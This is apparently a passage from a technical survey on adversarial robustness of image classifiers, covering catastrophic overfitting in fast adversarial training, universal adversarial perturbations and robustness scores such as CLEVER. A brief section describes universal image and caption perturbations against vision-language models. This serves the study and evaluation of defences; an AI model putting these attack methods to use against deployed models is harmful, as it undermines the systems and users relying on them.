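The first two networks differ by 0.14 points in clean accuracy and by 44 points under attack.

The collapse is abrupt. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one network through it. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

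They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. If the loss were linear within that budget, the alignment would be 1 and FGSM would be the best possible attack. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image had become nearly unrelated to the gradients around it.

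Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help by giving the network more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but setting every pixel's change to plus or minus the full budget, which removes the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety doesn't seem to matter. They think a random start helps by shortening the perturbation, because part of the step undoes the random offset or runs into the limit of the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the average l2 length is that of an FGSM step of about 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as training with random starts, at 45.35% against 45.60%. FGSM's linear approximation is better for shorter steps, but training still fails at larger budgets. With random starts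 and no early stopping, it worked up to a budget of 9/255 and gave 0% accuracy under attack at 10/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, so depth isn't necessary either. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified tiny noise, switching on many ReLU units. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

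### The distorted boundary

FGSM training only shows the network images at the full distance, so nothing in the loss penalises errors closer in. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found such errors and called the effect decision boundary distortion. They measured it as

d = share of images, among those correct at both ends of the FGSM step, with an error somewhere between

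and estimated it by testing 100 points along each step. In one long training run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. It later disappeared for a while, and robustness returned with it. From epoch 72 both failed again, this time for good.

Their remedy is a coarse search for the boundary distance. For each training image they test a few equally spaced points along the FGSM direction and train on the nearest one that gives an error, or on the full step if none does. These are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs:

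| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random point | 84.5 | 95.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| The same, with three test points per line | 87.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 39.4 |

The search prevents the collapse and takes 3.9 hours, compared with 11.1 for PGD training, but the resulting classifier is less robust. Varying the step size over time by the same average amount, but equally for all images, did not prevent the collapse, so the distance has to suit the individual image.

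The collapsed network is more accurate under FGSM than without any attack. Kim and colleagues report that its accuracy under FGSM drops from 95.1% to 84.4% if one attacks only the images it already classifies correctly. The 10.7-point difference comes from images that the network gets wrong until FGSM perturbs them. A plausible reason is that FGSM computes its step from the true label, so the step can carry information about the label that the network learns to use. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a planted trigger instead of the image.

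### Is the problem solved?

Many remedies now exist, and some work well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalizes low gradient alignment, and they used it to train at budgets up to 32/255 without a collapse. But it is slow. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty fast methods with the same architecture and training settings, and on CIFAR-10 GradAlign took 5,612 seconds, against 6,954 for PGD training. The best one-step methods took well under half the time of PGD training and reached about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with averaged weights.

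Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so these scores don't show that training was stable. Even plain FGSM training scores 37.3% under AutoAttack when the checkpoint is chosen this way, presumably because that checkpoint comes from before the collapse. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still describes many fast methods as prone to catastrophic overfitting.

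*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) offers a reason why the failure keeps coming back. Pan measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from the running average of the weights, which stayed robust, to the weights after a collapse. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, while 69% to 77% of the robustness was lost, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than a set amount. The method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none with it, and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs.

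This evidence is encouraging but rather narrow. Pan reports that the reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too. The reset also relies on ten-step PGD to detect the collapse. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the ELLE method averaged 50.7% under ten-step PGD, 47.2% under 50-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation over three runs was 25.3 points. If two of the runs were alike, they would have scored about 47% under AutoAttack and the third about 3%. The third run would still have scored around 47% or more under ten-step PGD, so a monitor based on that attack might well have missed the collapse. Catastrophic overfitting at a budget of 8/255 thus looks avoidable, provided that someone checks each trained network with stronger attacks.

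### Checking a fixed-direction result

The check that takes the least computation is to scan the same line at shorter distances, which finds the errors in Kim and colleagues' collapsed network. But scanning may not be enough for every kind of one-step training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) studied networks trained on one step of DeepFool, an attack that aims for the nearest boundary. After these networks collapsed, the perturbations became too small to be useful, and no new boundary appeared along the attack's direction.

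One can also compare the loss before and after the FGSM step. To first order, the step can only raise the loss, so if the loss falls, the gradient was misleading at that distance. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such inputs abnormal adversarial examples. It found a few of them before the collapse, so they may give early warning of it.

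Adding steps is the most obvious test of the direction, but a few may not be enough. After a collapse, Pan measured an accuracy of up to 86% under three-step PGD on a network that ten-step PGD defeated. The steps must also be long enough to use the budget. Rossolini's five-step l2 attack moves the input by 0.25 per step, so by at most 1.25 in total. Doubling its budget from 1 to 2 raised its success on ViT-B only from 55.0% to 55.5%, while 20 steps gave 86.6% and 91.4% at those budgets. An evaluator should keep adding steps until the result stops changing.

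Random restarts make it less likely that every run of the attack gets stuck in the same place. On ImageNet networks with sound one-step training, Wong and colleagues found that going from one restart to ten lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. A large drop would suggest that the attack is getting stuck on the loss surface and that more restarts would find more errors. A small drop is less informative, because masked gradients can make every run fail in the same way.

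Gradient-free searches, such as hard-label ray searches and Square Attack, avoid that problem but need many queries. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. If a gradient-free search finds errors that PGD missed at the same budget, masking is a likely cause, because PGD has more information and should normally have the advantage.

Finally, one can compute perturbations on another network and apply them to the one being tested. This can expose errors that the tested network's own gradients hide, but a network that withstands these perturbations may still not be robust. Kim and colleagues tested their collapsed network on PGD images made with a large, ordinarily trained network. It classified 80.8% correctly, although PGD on its own gradients reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. The seven-step PGD network scored 83.8% on the same test,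 so transfer from that source barely distinguished a robust network from one with almost no robustness. A robust network of similar design might be a better source. Someone with access to the training run could easily try an earlier checkpoint or the running average of the weights.

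## One direction applied to every input

A universal perturbation is a single change v that an attacker adds to every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) requires the norm of v to be within a perturbation budget ξ and its fooling rate to reach a chosen target. The fooling rate is the share of inputs x for which the prediction at x + v differs from the prediction at x.

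The fooling rate differs slightly from adversarial error because it ignores the true label. An image that is already misclassified without the perturbation counts towards the fooling rate only if the perturbation changes its predicted class, and it counts even if the new class is correct.

The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) points out that most of the computation happens before the attack. Once the attacker has the perturbation v, attacking each new image takes one addition and no gradient computation.

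### Building one perturbation from many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with v = 0 and go through a set of training images one at a time. For each image xᵢ, the algorithm does the following:

1. It checks whether v already changes the prediction for xᵢ. If so, it moves on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool to look for the smallest extra perturbation r, in l2, that takes xᵢ + v across the decision boundary.
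3. It replaces v by v + r and projects the result back into the budget, as in PGD.

A step that fools one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes over the training images and stops when the fooling rate on them reaches the target. It doesn't look for the shortest universal perturbation, and the result depends on the order of the images. Five orders gave five perturbations for GoogLeNet, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1.

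The main experiment used 10,000 training images to compute v and tested it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the budgets were 2,000 in l2 and 10 in l-infinity. An l2 length of 2,000 is about 4% of an average image's length, or roughly 5 grey levels per pixel value. The table gives the fooling rates in percent. Its last column gives the range when the l-infinity perturbation made for one network is applied to the other five.

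| Network | l2 | l-infinity | l-infinity, on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6 | 93.3 | 39.9–74.0 |
| VGG-F | 87.0 | 93.7 | 42.1–71.8 |
| VGG-16 | 90.3 | 78.3 | 55.8–73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 53.6–73.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0 | 78.9 | 39.2–46.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 45.5–50.5 |

Perturbations transfer best between closely related networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. Most of the fooled images ended up in a few "dominant" classes, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the input space.

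### A direction nobody chose

We can judge how unusual these directions are only if we know how far an input can move in a random direction before the classifier's prediction changes.

Suppose the boundary is flat and r is the minimum adversarial distance in l2. Let n be the unit vector that points straight at the boundary. Moving a distance t along a unit vector v brings the input closer to the boundary by t(n · v), so

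boundary distance along v = r / (n · v).

If v is random, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. We can choose the axes so that n is the first one, which makes n · v the first coordinate of v. Its typical size is therefore 1/√d, and the distance to the boundary along v is typically about √d times r. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

Distances vary widely around this figure. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. In high dimensions n · v is approximately normal, so about 16% of random directions reach the boundary within √d·r, and 1% reach it within 0.43√d·r. Even excluding the directions that lead away, the average distance is infinite because n · v can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a median or a low percentile is more useful.

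Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a version of this rule for linear classifiers with two classes. They define robustness to random noise as the largest distance at which a random perturbation changes the prediction with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.01, they proved that its average over the inputs is between 0.31√d and 1.07√d times the average minimum adversarial distance. For a linear support vector machine that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, they measured averages of 0.08 for the worst direction and 0.97 for random ones, a factor of 12. The bell curve predicts the same factor for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, because 0.43 × √784 is about 12. Two polynomial classifiers, whose boundaries are curved, had factors of about 11 and 10.

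*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the rule to curved boundaries and to a case between random and worst-case noise. In the second case, the attacker chooses the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The part of n that lies in the subspace has length about √(m/d), so the distance is about √(d/m) times r. If m is 1% of d, the attacker needs only ten times the minimum adversarial distance. On four networks, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, the measured distances at this m averaged 4% to 10% above the prediction.

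That strongly supports the rule in subspaces, but it doesn't test a single random direction, since 1% of d is still about 1,500 dimensions for a 224 × 224 colour image. Curvature also matters much more when m = 1, because the line to the boundary is about √d·r long. Over that distance, a boundary with curvature κ bends by about κdr²/2. This is small compared with r only if the boundary's radius of curvature, 1/κ, is much larger than dr/2, or about 75,000 times the minimum adversarial distance. The 2016 paper estimates from two-dimensional slices of the boundary that its own curvature condition holds for m of about d/1,000, which is still some 150 dimensions. Having many rival classes also tends to shorten the distance, since crossing any one boundary is enough. The factor of 388 is therefore a rough guide for a real ImageNet network, though probably of the right order of magnitude.

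### Why one direction can fool most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that √d·r is about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. This makes r about 50. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore about 40 times as long as the smallest perturbation for a typical image and a tenth as long as a random perturbation typically needs to be to change the label. When they rescaled different perturbations to this length and tested them on CaffeNet, the universal one changed the predicted label for 85% of images and random ones did so for 10%.

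If the boundaries were flat, a step of 2,000 along v would reach a boundary 50 away when the cosine between v and n was about 0.026. The universal direction can therefore be within two degrees of perpendicular to an image's shortest path to the boundary and still fool the classifier. It only has to be ten times better aligned with that path than a random direction, but this has to hold for most images at once.

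That would be impossible if the images' shortest paths to the boundary were unrelated. Suppose k images each lie a distance r from a flat boundary, and their n vectors are all perpendicular. To fool all of them, v must reach at least r along each of the k directions, so its length must be at least √k times r. A length of 2,000 would be enough to fool about 1,500 such images, but the CaffeNet perturbation fooled about 43,000. This calculation is rough because distances vary between images, but the difference is so large that many images must have similar shortest paths to the boundary.

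Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images, rescaled each perturbation to unit length, and collected them in a matrix. The matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the collection lies along each of its perpendicular axes, fell off much faster than those of a matrix of random vectors. A random vector of length 2,000 within the span of the 100 axes with the largest singular values fooled nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a fully random vector of the same length. The algorithm does much better than 38% because it searches for a good direction instead of picking one at random.

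Researchers agree less on why similar directions push different inputs across the decision boundary. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) traces universal perturbations to the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, under which the best direction hardly depends on the input. An earlier theory by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derives these perturbations from the curvature of the decision boundary, but *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) objects that the theory's curvature conditions are hard to verify in practice.

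### Measuring the distance along a shared direction

Like any error rate at one budget, the fooling rate doesn't show how close each input's prediction came to changing. An evaluator who has v can find each input's boundary distance along v and plot, for each t, the share of inputs whose distance is at most t. The searches are the same as for a per-input direction.

At any t, this share is at least the fooling rate of the perturbation tv, and the two are equal only if no input that has changed class changes back before t.

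In one experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-F on a mixture of clean and perturbed images, making each perturbed image with the smallest multiple of v that fooled the network. They found that this led to less overfitting than adding the same v to every image. After fine-tuning, a new universal perturbation fooled 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. After a second round, the rate was 80.0%, so the defence had stopped improving.

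Testing on the images used to compute v can distort the curve, because the algorithm fits v to them. The direction may also work well only at the perturbation budget for which the algorithm computed it, which would distort the curve at other budgets. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) avoids this problem with a method whose result can be rescaled to any norm. Clipping can also distort the curve, because it leaves each image with a slightly different displacement.

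NSS also works with a universal direction, but its cap will apply more often because the direction may widen every gap for some inputs.

### Fixing the direction and freeing the length

In a two-class linear classifier, a shared perturbation v can cause errors in only one class. If v pushes 3s towards the decision boundary, it pushes 7s away from it. An attacker who can choose how far and in which direction to move each image along the same line can cause errors in both classes.

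Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, study an attack that adds τᵢv to image i, where v is a fixed unit vector and the attacker chooses each τᵢ between −ε and ε. Their motivation comes from game theory. A classifier that knows a universal perturbation in advance can cancel it by subtracting it from every input, but this fails if the attacker may leave some images unchanged. The argument assumes that the classifier can respond to the attack, so it has little bearing on a network whose weights are already fixed.

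Their method for finding v is more directly useful. Let gᵢ be the loss gradient at image i. To first order, adding τᵢv raises the loss by τᵢ(v · gᵢ). Choi and Farnia subtract a penalty of λτᵢ²/2 for the length, where λ sets its strength. The best length is then (v · gᵢ)/λ, and the net gain is

(v · gᵢ)² / 2λ.

The v with the largest total gain is the top principal component of the gradients, the axis that captures the most of their squared length. A perturbation that is the same for every image would instead follow the average gradient, to the same approximation. If half the gradients are g and the other half −g, the average is zero and has no direction, while the principal component points along g. Squaring also gives long gradients the most weight, so images that the network classifies very confidently hardly affect v, because their gradients are usually short.

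Choi and Farnia used a budget of 10% of the mean image norm, about two and a half times the relative l2 budget of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, so the two sets of fooling rates aren't comparable. These are their ImageNet results in percent:

| Network | Standard gradient-based universal perturbation | Principal component, constant length | Principal component, length chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
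| ResNet-18 | 71.4 | 93.6 | 96.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.3 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.9 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| CaffeNet | 76.9 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| VGG-19 | 79.8 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 78.8 | 92.7 | 95.2 |

Choosing the perturbation's length separately for each image adds only 2 to 4 points. Most of the improvement over the standard perturbation comes from the better direction and remains when every image gets the same length. Choosing the length per image may help more at smaller budgets, where fewer images are already past their boundary.

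On the four datasets for which Choi and Farnia report fooling rates, the constant length did better than the free one in 5 of 24 cases. An exact search couldn't produce this result if both lengths had the same limit, because the free length could always equal the constant one. The result probably occurs because Choi and Farnia choose lengths to raise the loss, which doesn't always change the predicted class. Searching along v in both directions for the distance to the decision boundary would avoid the problem.

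They also report that directions made for one ImageNet network transferred better to others, with fooling rates between 45% and 80%, compared with 11% to 64% for standard gradient-based perturbations. The cosines between different networks' principal components were between 0.13 and 0.35 in absolute value (the sign doesn't matter if the length can be negative). The standard perturbations were almost perpendicular to each other, yet some still transferred fairly well, so a low cosine between two universal directions doesn't mean that they exploit different weaknesses.

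### How universal perturbations differ from per-input ones

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that universal perturbations differ in kind from per-input ones, rather than being a kind of average of them. They used PGD to make both types, always with a target class, and worked mainly with a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

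When magnified, the universal perturbations showed recognisable pieces of the target class, such as birds or the heads of cats. When Park and colleagues cut out random patches and tested each alone, those that fooled the network most often were also the most recognisable. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas the success rate of per-input perturbations fell to chance (10%) after a shift of more than eight pixels.

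Park and colleagues also measured how much of the perturbation's pattern is useful for classifying real images. They perturbed each training image towards a random class, labelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the result, so only the perturbations connected the images to their labels. The new network classified 74.5% of unmodified test images correctly when each training image had its own perturbation, 34.3% when 16 images shared one, and 23.2% when the perturbations were universal.

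Universal perturbations seem to rely on a few bold patterns that push the network toward a class in almost any image, while per-input perturbations use many faint patterns that depend on the image. The same change in training may therefore affect robustness to each type differently.

Park and colleagues also found that universal perturbations transferred less well to other networks than per-input ones, whereas *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* describes them as often more transferable. Park and colleagues required the second network to predict the target class, which is harder to achieve than just changing its prediction, and they studied only PGD. Which kind transfers better may well depend on the attack and on what counts as success.

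### Newer attacks and newer models

Attack methods have improved a good deal since 2016, but many papers still test them on the same older networks. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025), whose method needs no real training images, mainly targets AlexNet, two VGGs, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that with 500 training images its method fools AlexNet on 96.1% of inputs, compared with 48.7% for the 2016 algorithm. The same perturbation fools ResNet-152 on only 33.9%.

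Training affects robustness as well as architecture does. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 with seven networks of the same design that learned their features without labels. Under universal perturbations, the supervised network lost 50% of its accuracy. MoCoV3, the most resistant network, lost 38%, while MoCoV1, an early version of the same method, lost 77%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between the first two versions of MoCo to an extra nonlinear part of the network used in training, but the public models also differ in other ways.

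*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, to build universal perturbations and tested them on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models trained to resist attack. These models weakened the attack, but it reportedly still succeeded more often than four earlier attacks.

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attacks models that combine vision and language by adding one perturbation to every image and replacing a word in every caption. Words are discrete, so the text half of the attack has no direction along which to measure distance.

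It is also less clear what counts as fooling a model that writes an answer instead of choosing a class. *VisInject* (2026) tested universal image perturbations on four open models and argues against counting every changed answer as a success, because it may not contain what the attacker wanted. It scores whether the answer changed separately from whether it contained the attacker's intended content. The fooling rate and boundary distance for such a model depend on which of these outcomes the evaluator chooses.

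### What a low fooling rate leaves open

The minimum adversarial distance is taken over all directions, including universal ones, so if a universal perturbation of length t has a fooling rate of 80%, at least 80% of the inputs have a minimum adversarial distance of at most t. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) treats universal perturbations as evidence of systemic weaknesses in a model, which seems fair when one pattern changes the prediction on most images.

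A low fooling rate does not show that individual inputs are robust. In the example where the images' shortest paths to an error are perpendicular, every image is a distance r from an error, but a single perturbation must have a length of at least 100r to fool 10,000 of them. Such a classifier would pass a universal test at budgets far larger than those at which it fails on every image when each is perturbed separately.

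Real networks show a milder version of the same gap. The universal perturbation for VGG-16 fooled the network on 78.3% of images with an l-infinity budget of 10 grey levels. In Rossolini's tests, FGSM fooled a VGG-16 on 97.7% of images with a budget of 4. The supervised ResNet-50 that Çağatan and colleagues tested kept half its accuracy under universal perturbations, while 20-step PGD fooled a ResNet-50 on all of Rossolini's images.

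A low fooling rate shows robustness only to the perturbation tested, not to universal attacks in general. On ResNet-50, Choi and Farnia's standard method fooled 56.3% of images, while their principal component, at constant length, fooled 92.2%. An evaluator who had run only the standard method would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness to universal attacks.

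## Per-input scores that look beyond one direction

An input can be classified correctly under both a universal perturbation and its own FGSM step, yet be misclassified after a small perturbation in another direction. Several scores try to account for every direction around an input. Some give upper or lower estimates of the minimum adversarial distance. Others estimate how common errors are at a given distance, because two inputs whose nearest errors are equally close may differ in how hard those errors are to find.

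### Attacks that look for the nearest error

A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. An early example is DeepFool (2016), which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used to build universal perturbations. At each step it treats every gap as linear. If the gap to rival j is Gⱼ and its gradient is ∇Gⱼ, the nearest point at which the linear approximation reaches zero lies against the gradient, at an l2 distance of

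Gⱼ / ‖∇Gⱼ‖₂.

This is the NSS ratio, except that it uses the best direction for each rival instead of a shared v. DeepFool moves to the nearest of these points, recalculates the gaps and gradients there, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

DeepFool's first step is exact for a linear classifier, but when the boundary is curved, the method can stop farther from the input than the nearest error. For example, suppose a classifier has the gap G = 1 − a − 4b², whose boundary is a parabola around the input (0, 0). DeepFool's first step goes along a to (1, 0), where the gap is exactly zero, so it stops at a distance of 1. The nearest error is at a distance of 0.484, but DeepFool doesn't move back towards the input once it has reached a boundary.

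Newer attacks keep searching after their first success. Scionis and colleagues adapted PGD in this way and called the result APGD_min. It starts with a radius from the same kind of linear estimate and takes PGD steps within that radius. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, and after a failure, it expands it.

No single attack finds the smallest perturbation on every image, so Scionis and colleagues ran several and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. They divided a limited number of queries per image (each a forward or backward pass) among attacks from a pool of seven. A greedy procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the measured curves most per extra query. They chose the allocation on 17 robust models and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table compares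 their ensembles at 12,000 queries with AutoAttack on those 13 models.

| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average advantage at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The whole-curve comparison may slightly overstate the ensembles' advantage. AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below the line between two budgets, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Several of the l-infinity results differ by less than 0.3 on a scale of 100, so this could affect the count. AutoAttack keeps a small lead in l-infinity at the standard budget, where no interpolation is needed.

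The improvement can be large in l2. On one ImageNet model trained for l-infinity robustness, 20.3% of the images survived AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 3, but only 15.5% survived the ensemble. So for at least 48 of the 203 images that survived AutoAttack, some perturbation within the budget still caused an error.

Each distance such an attack reports is the distance to an actual error, so more queries can never increase it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model without running its remaining queries. This settles only the order of the measured curves. The established model's true distances could still be shorter than those measured, particularly if its gradients don't lead the attacks to the nearest errors, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge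 that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks.

The choice of norm matters here as well. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first of 20 in l-infinity came 16th in l2.

### Adversarial frequency and severity

Once an evaluator has a distance for each input, the next problem is how to summarise them. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed two numbers for a threshold ε:

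frequency = share of inputs whose minimum adversarial distance is at most ε

severity = average minimum adversarial distance of those inputs

Despite its name, a smaller severity is worse, because the errors are closer. Frequency is essentially one point on the robustness-perturbation curve, and severity adds how close the failures below the threshold are. For the two classifiers of night and day photographs, they come to:

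| Threshold | Midpoint, frequency | Midpoint, severity | Edge, frequency | Edge, severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 33% | 2.0 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 3.5 | 67% | 2.5 | 50% | 1.1 |

At the higher threshold frequency favours the edge classifier, while severity shows that its failures are much closer.

However, severity can get worse when a classifier improves. Suppose the edge classifier's photograph at distance 2.1 moved out to 2.6 and nothing else changed. At a threshold of 2.5, the frequency would fall to 33%, but the severity would worsen from 1.1 to 0.6 because the average would no longer include its least fragile photograph.

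Bastani and colleagues calculate the distances by searching only the region around the input where the ReLU network is linear. Finding the closest point in that region with a different label is then a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Any solution is a real adversarial example, so the calculated distance can be larger than the true minimum but not smaller.

It is likely to be too large, for two reasons. First, the search is only for the class with the second-highest score, a shortcut that Agarwal and colleagues criticise. Second, the linear region may end before it contains any error. Sotoudeh and Thakur found thousands of linear pieces on lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, so a single region probably covers only a small part of the space within 20 grey levels, the threshold Bastani and colleagues used.

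Testing a network with the same attack used to train it can overstate its robustness. Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned an MNIST network on adversarial examples from an older attack, L-BFGS. The network became more robust when measured with L-BFGS, but not when measured with the linear program. A network fine-tuned on examples from the linear program improved by both measures.

### CLEVER and the steepest slope nearby

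Attacks give an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate a lower bound with a score called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

The Lipschitz constant of a function over some region is the greatest rate at which the function can change there per unit of distance. Let Lⱼ be this constant for the gap Gⱼ, within a ball of radius R around the input x. A perturbation δ inside the ball can reduce the gap by at most Lⱼ‖δ‖, so

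Gⱼ(x + δ) ≥ Gⱼ(x) − Lⱼ‖δ‖.

The gap cannot reach zero until ‖δ‖ is at least Gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. The prediction is therefore safe up to the distance

minimum over rivals j of Gⱼ(x) / Lⱼ,

or up to R if that is smaller, because Lⱼ describes only the inside of the ball. Compared with NSS, the gap is the same, but the closing speed along one direction at one point becomes the greatest closing speed in any direction at any point of the ball.

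For a smooth function, Lⱼ is the largest gradient norm within the ball. This is the l2 norm for l2 distances and the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, for l-infinity distances, for the same reason that this sum appears in the derivation of FGSM. Weng and colleagues also prove a version for ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous.

The parabola classifier illustrates the bound. At (0, 0) the gap is 1. The gradient is (−1, −8b), so its length is √(1 + 64b²), and the maximum length within a ball of radius R around (0, 0) is √(1 + 64R²).

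| Radius R | Lipschitz constant | Gap divided by constant | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 0.530 | 0.200 |
| 0.343 | 2.92 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| 0.5 | 4.12 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| 5 | 40.01 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Every safe distance is below the true minimum of 0.484, and the best radius gives 71% of that minimum. A small radius caps the result, while a large one includes steep slopes unrelated to the nearest error. The cap is necessary because without it the first row would give 0.530, which is above the true minimum.

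For a deep network nobody can calculate Lⱼ by hand, so Weng and colleagues estimate it:

1. They draw 1,024 random points in the ball, calculate the size of the gap's gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. They do this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. They fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent draws can follow only three families of distribution, and this is the one with a finite upper limit.
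4. They take the fitted upper limit as the estimate of Lⱼ and divide the gap by it.

The fit matters because the largest sampled value is probably smaller than the true maximum, and the fitted curve extrapolates beyond the sample. The method requires 512,000 gradient calculations for each image and rival class.

On eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Weng and colleagues reported average l2 scores that were 28% to 87% of the average distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. The l-infinity scores were only 8% to 31% of the distance found by an iterative FGSM. Either the attacks had missed much closer errors or the l-infinity scores were far below the true minimum distances. The parabola example makes the second explanation plausible, because Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5 throughout.

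### Why a CLEVER score is not a guarantee

If a score is a lower bound, no adversarial example can lie closer to the input than the score. Weng and colleagues checked this on ImageNet by counting the images for which the Carlini–Wagner attack had found an error at an l2 distance shorter than the score. Depending on the target class, these made up 0% to 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and 15% to 25% on Inception-v3. The true shares may be higher, since the attack doesn't always find the nearest error. Weng and colleagues report that on Inception-v3 the score was only slightly larger than the attack's distance in these cases.

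Some of their results on smaller networks are worse. On a plain CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, with the easiest wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the average distance to an error the attack had found was 0.262. On an MNIST network, Weng and colleagues tested a defence called bounded ReLU, which replaces each ReLU with a unit whose output stops rising at a ceiling. With the least likely class as the target, the results in l2 were:

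| MNIST network | Average CLEVER score | Average Carlini–Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 1.257 | 2.377 |
| Bounded ReLU | 3.312 | 2.349 |

The defence more than doubled the score, but the attack still found errors at almost the same distance. Gradient masking seems to explain this increase better than greater resilience, which is how Weng and colleagues interpret higher scores on defended networks. A unit at its ceiling contributes nothing to the gradient, so the sampled gradients shrink and the score grows, whether or not the errors are farther away.

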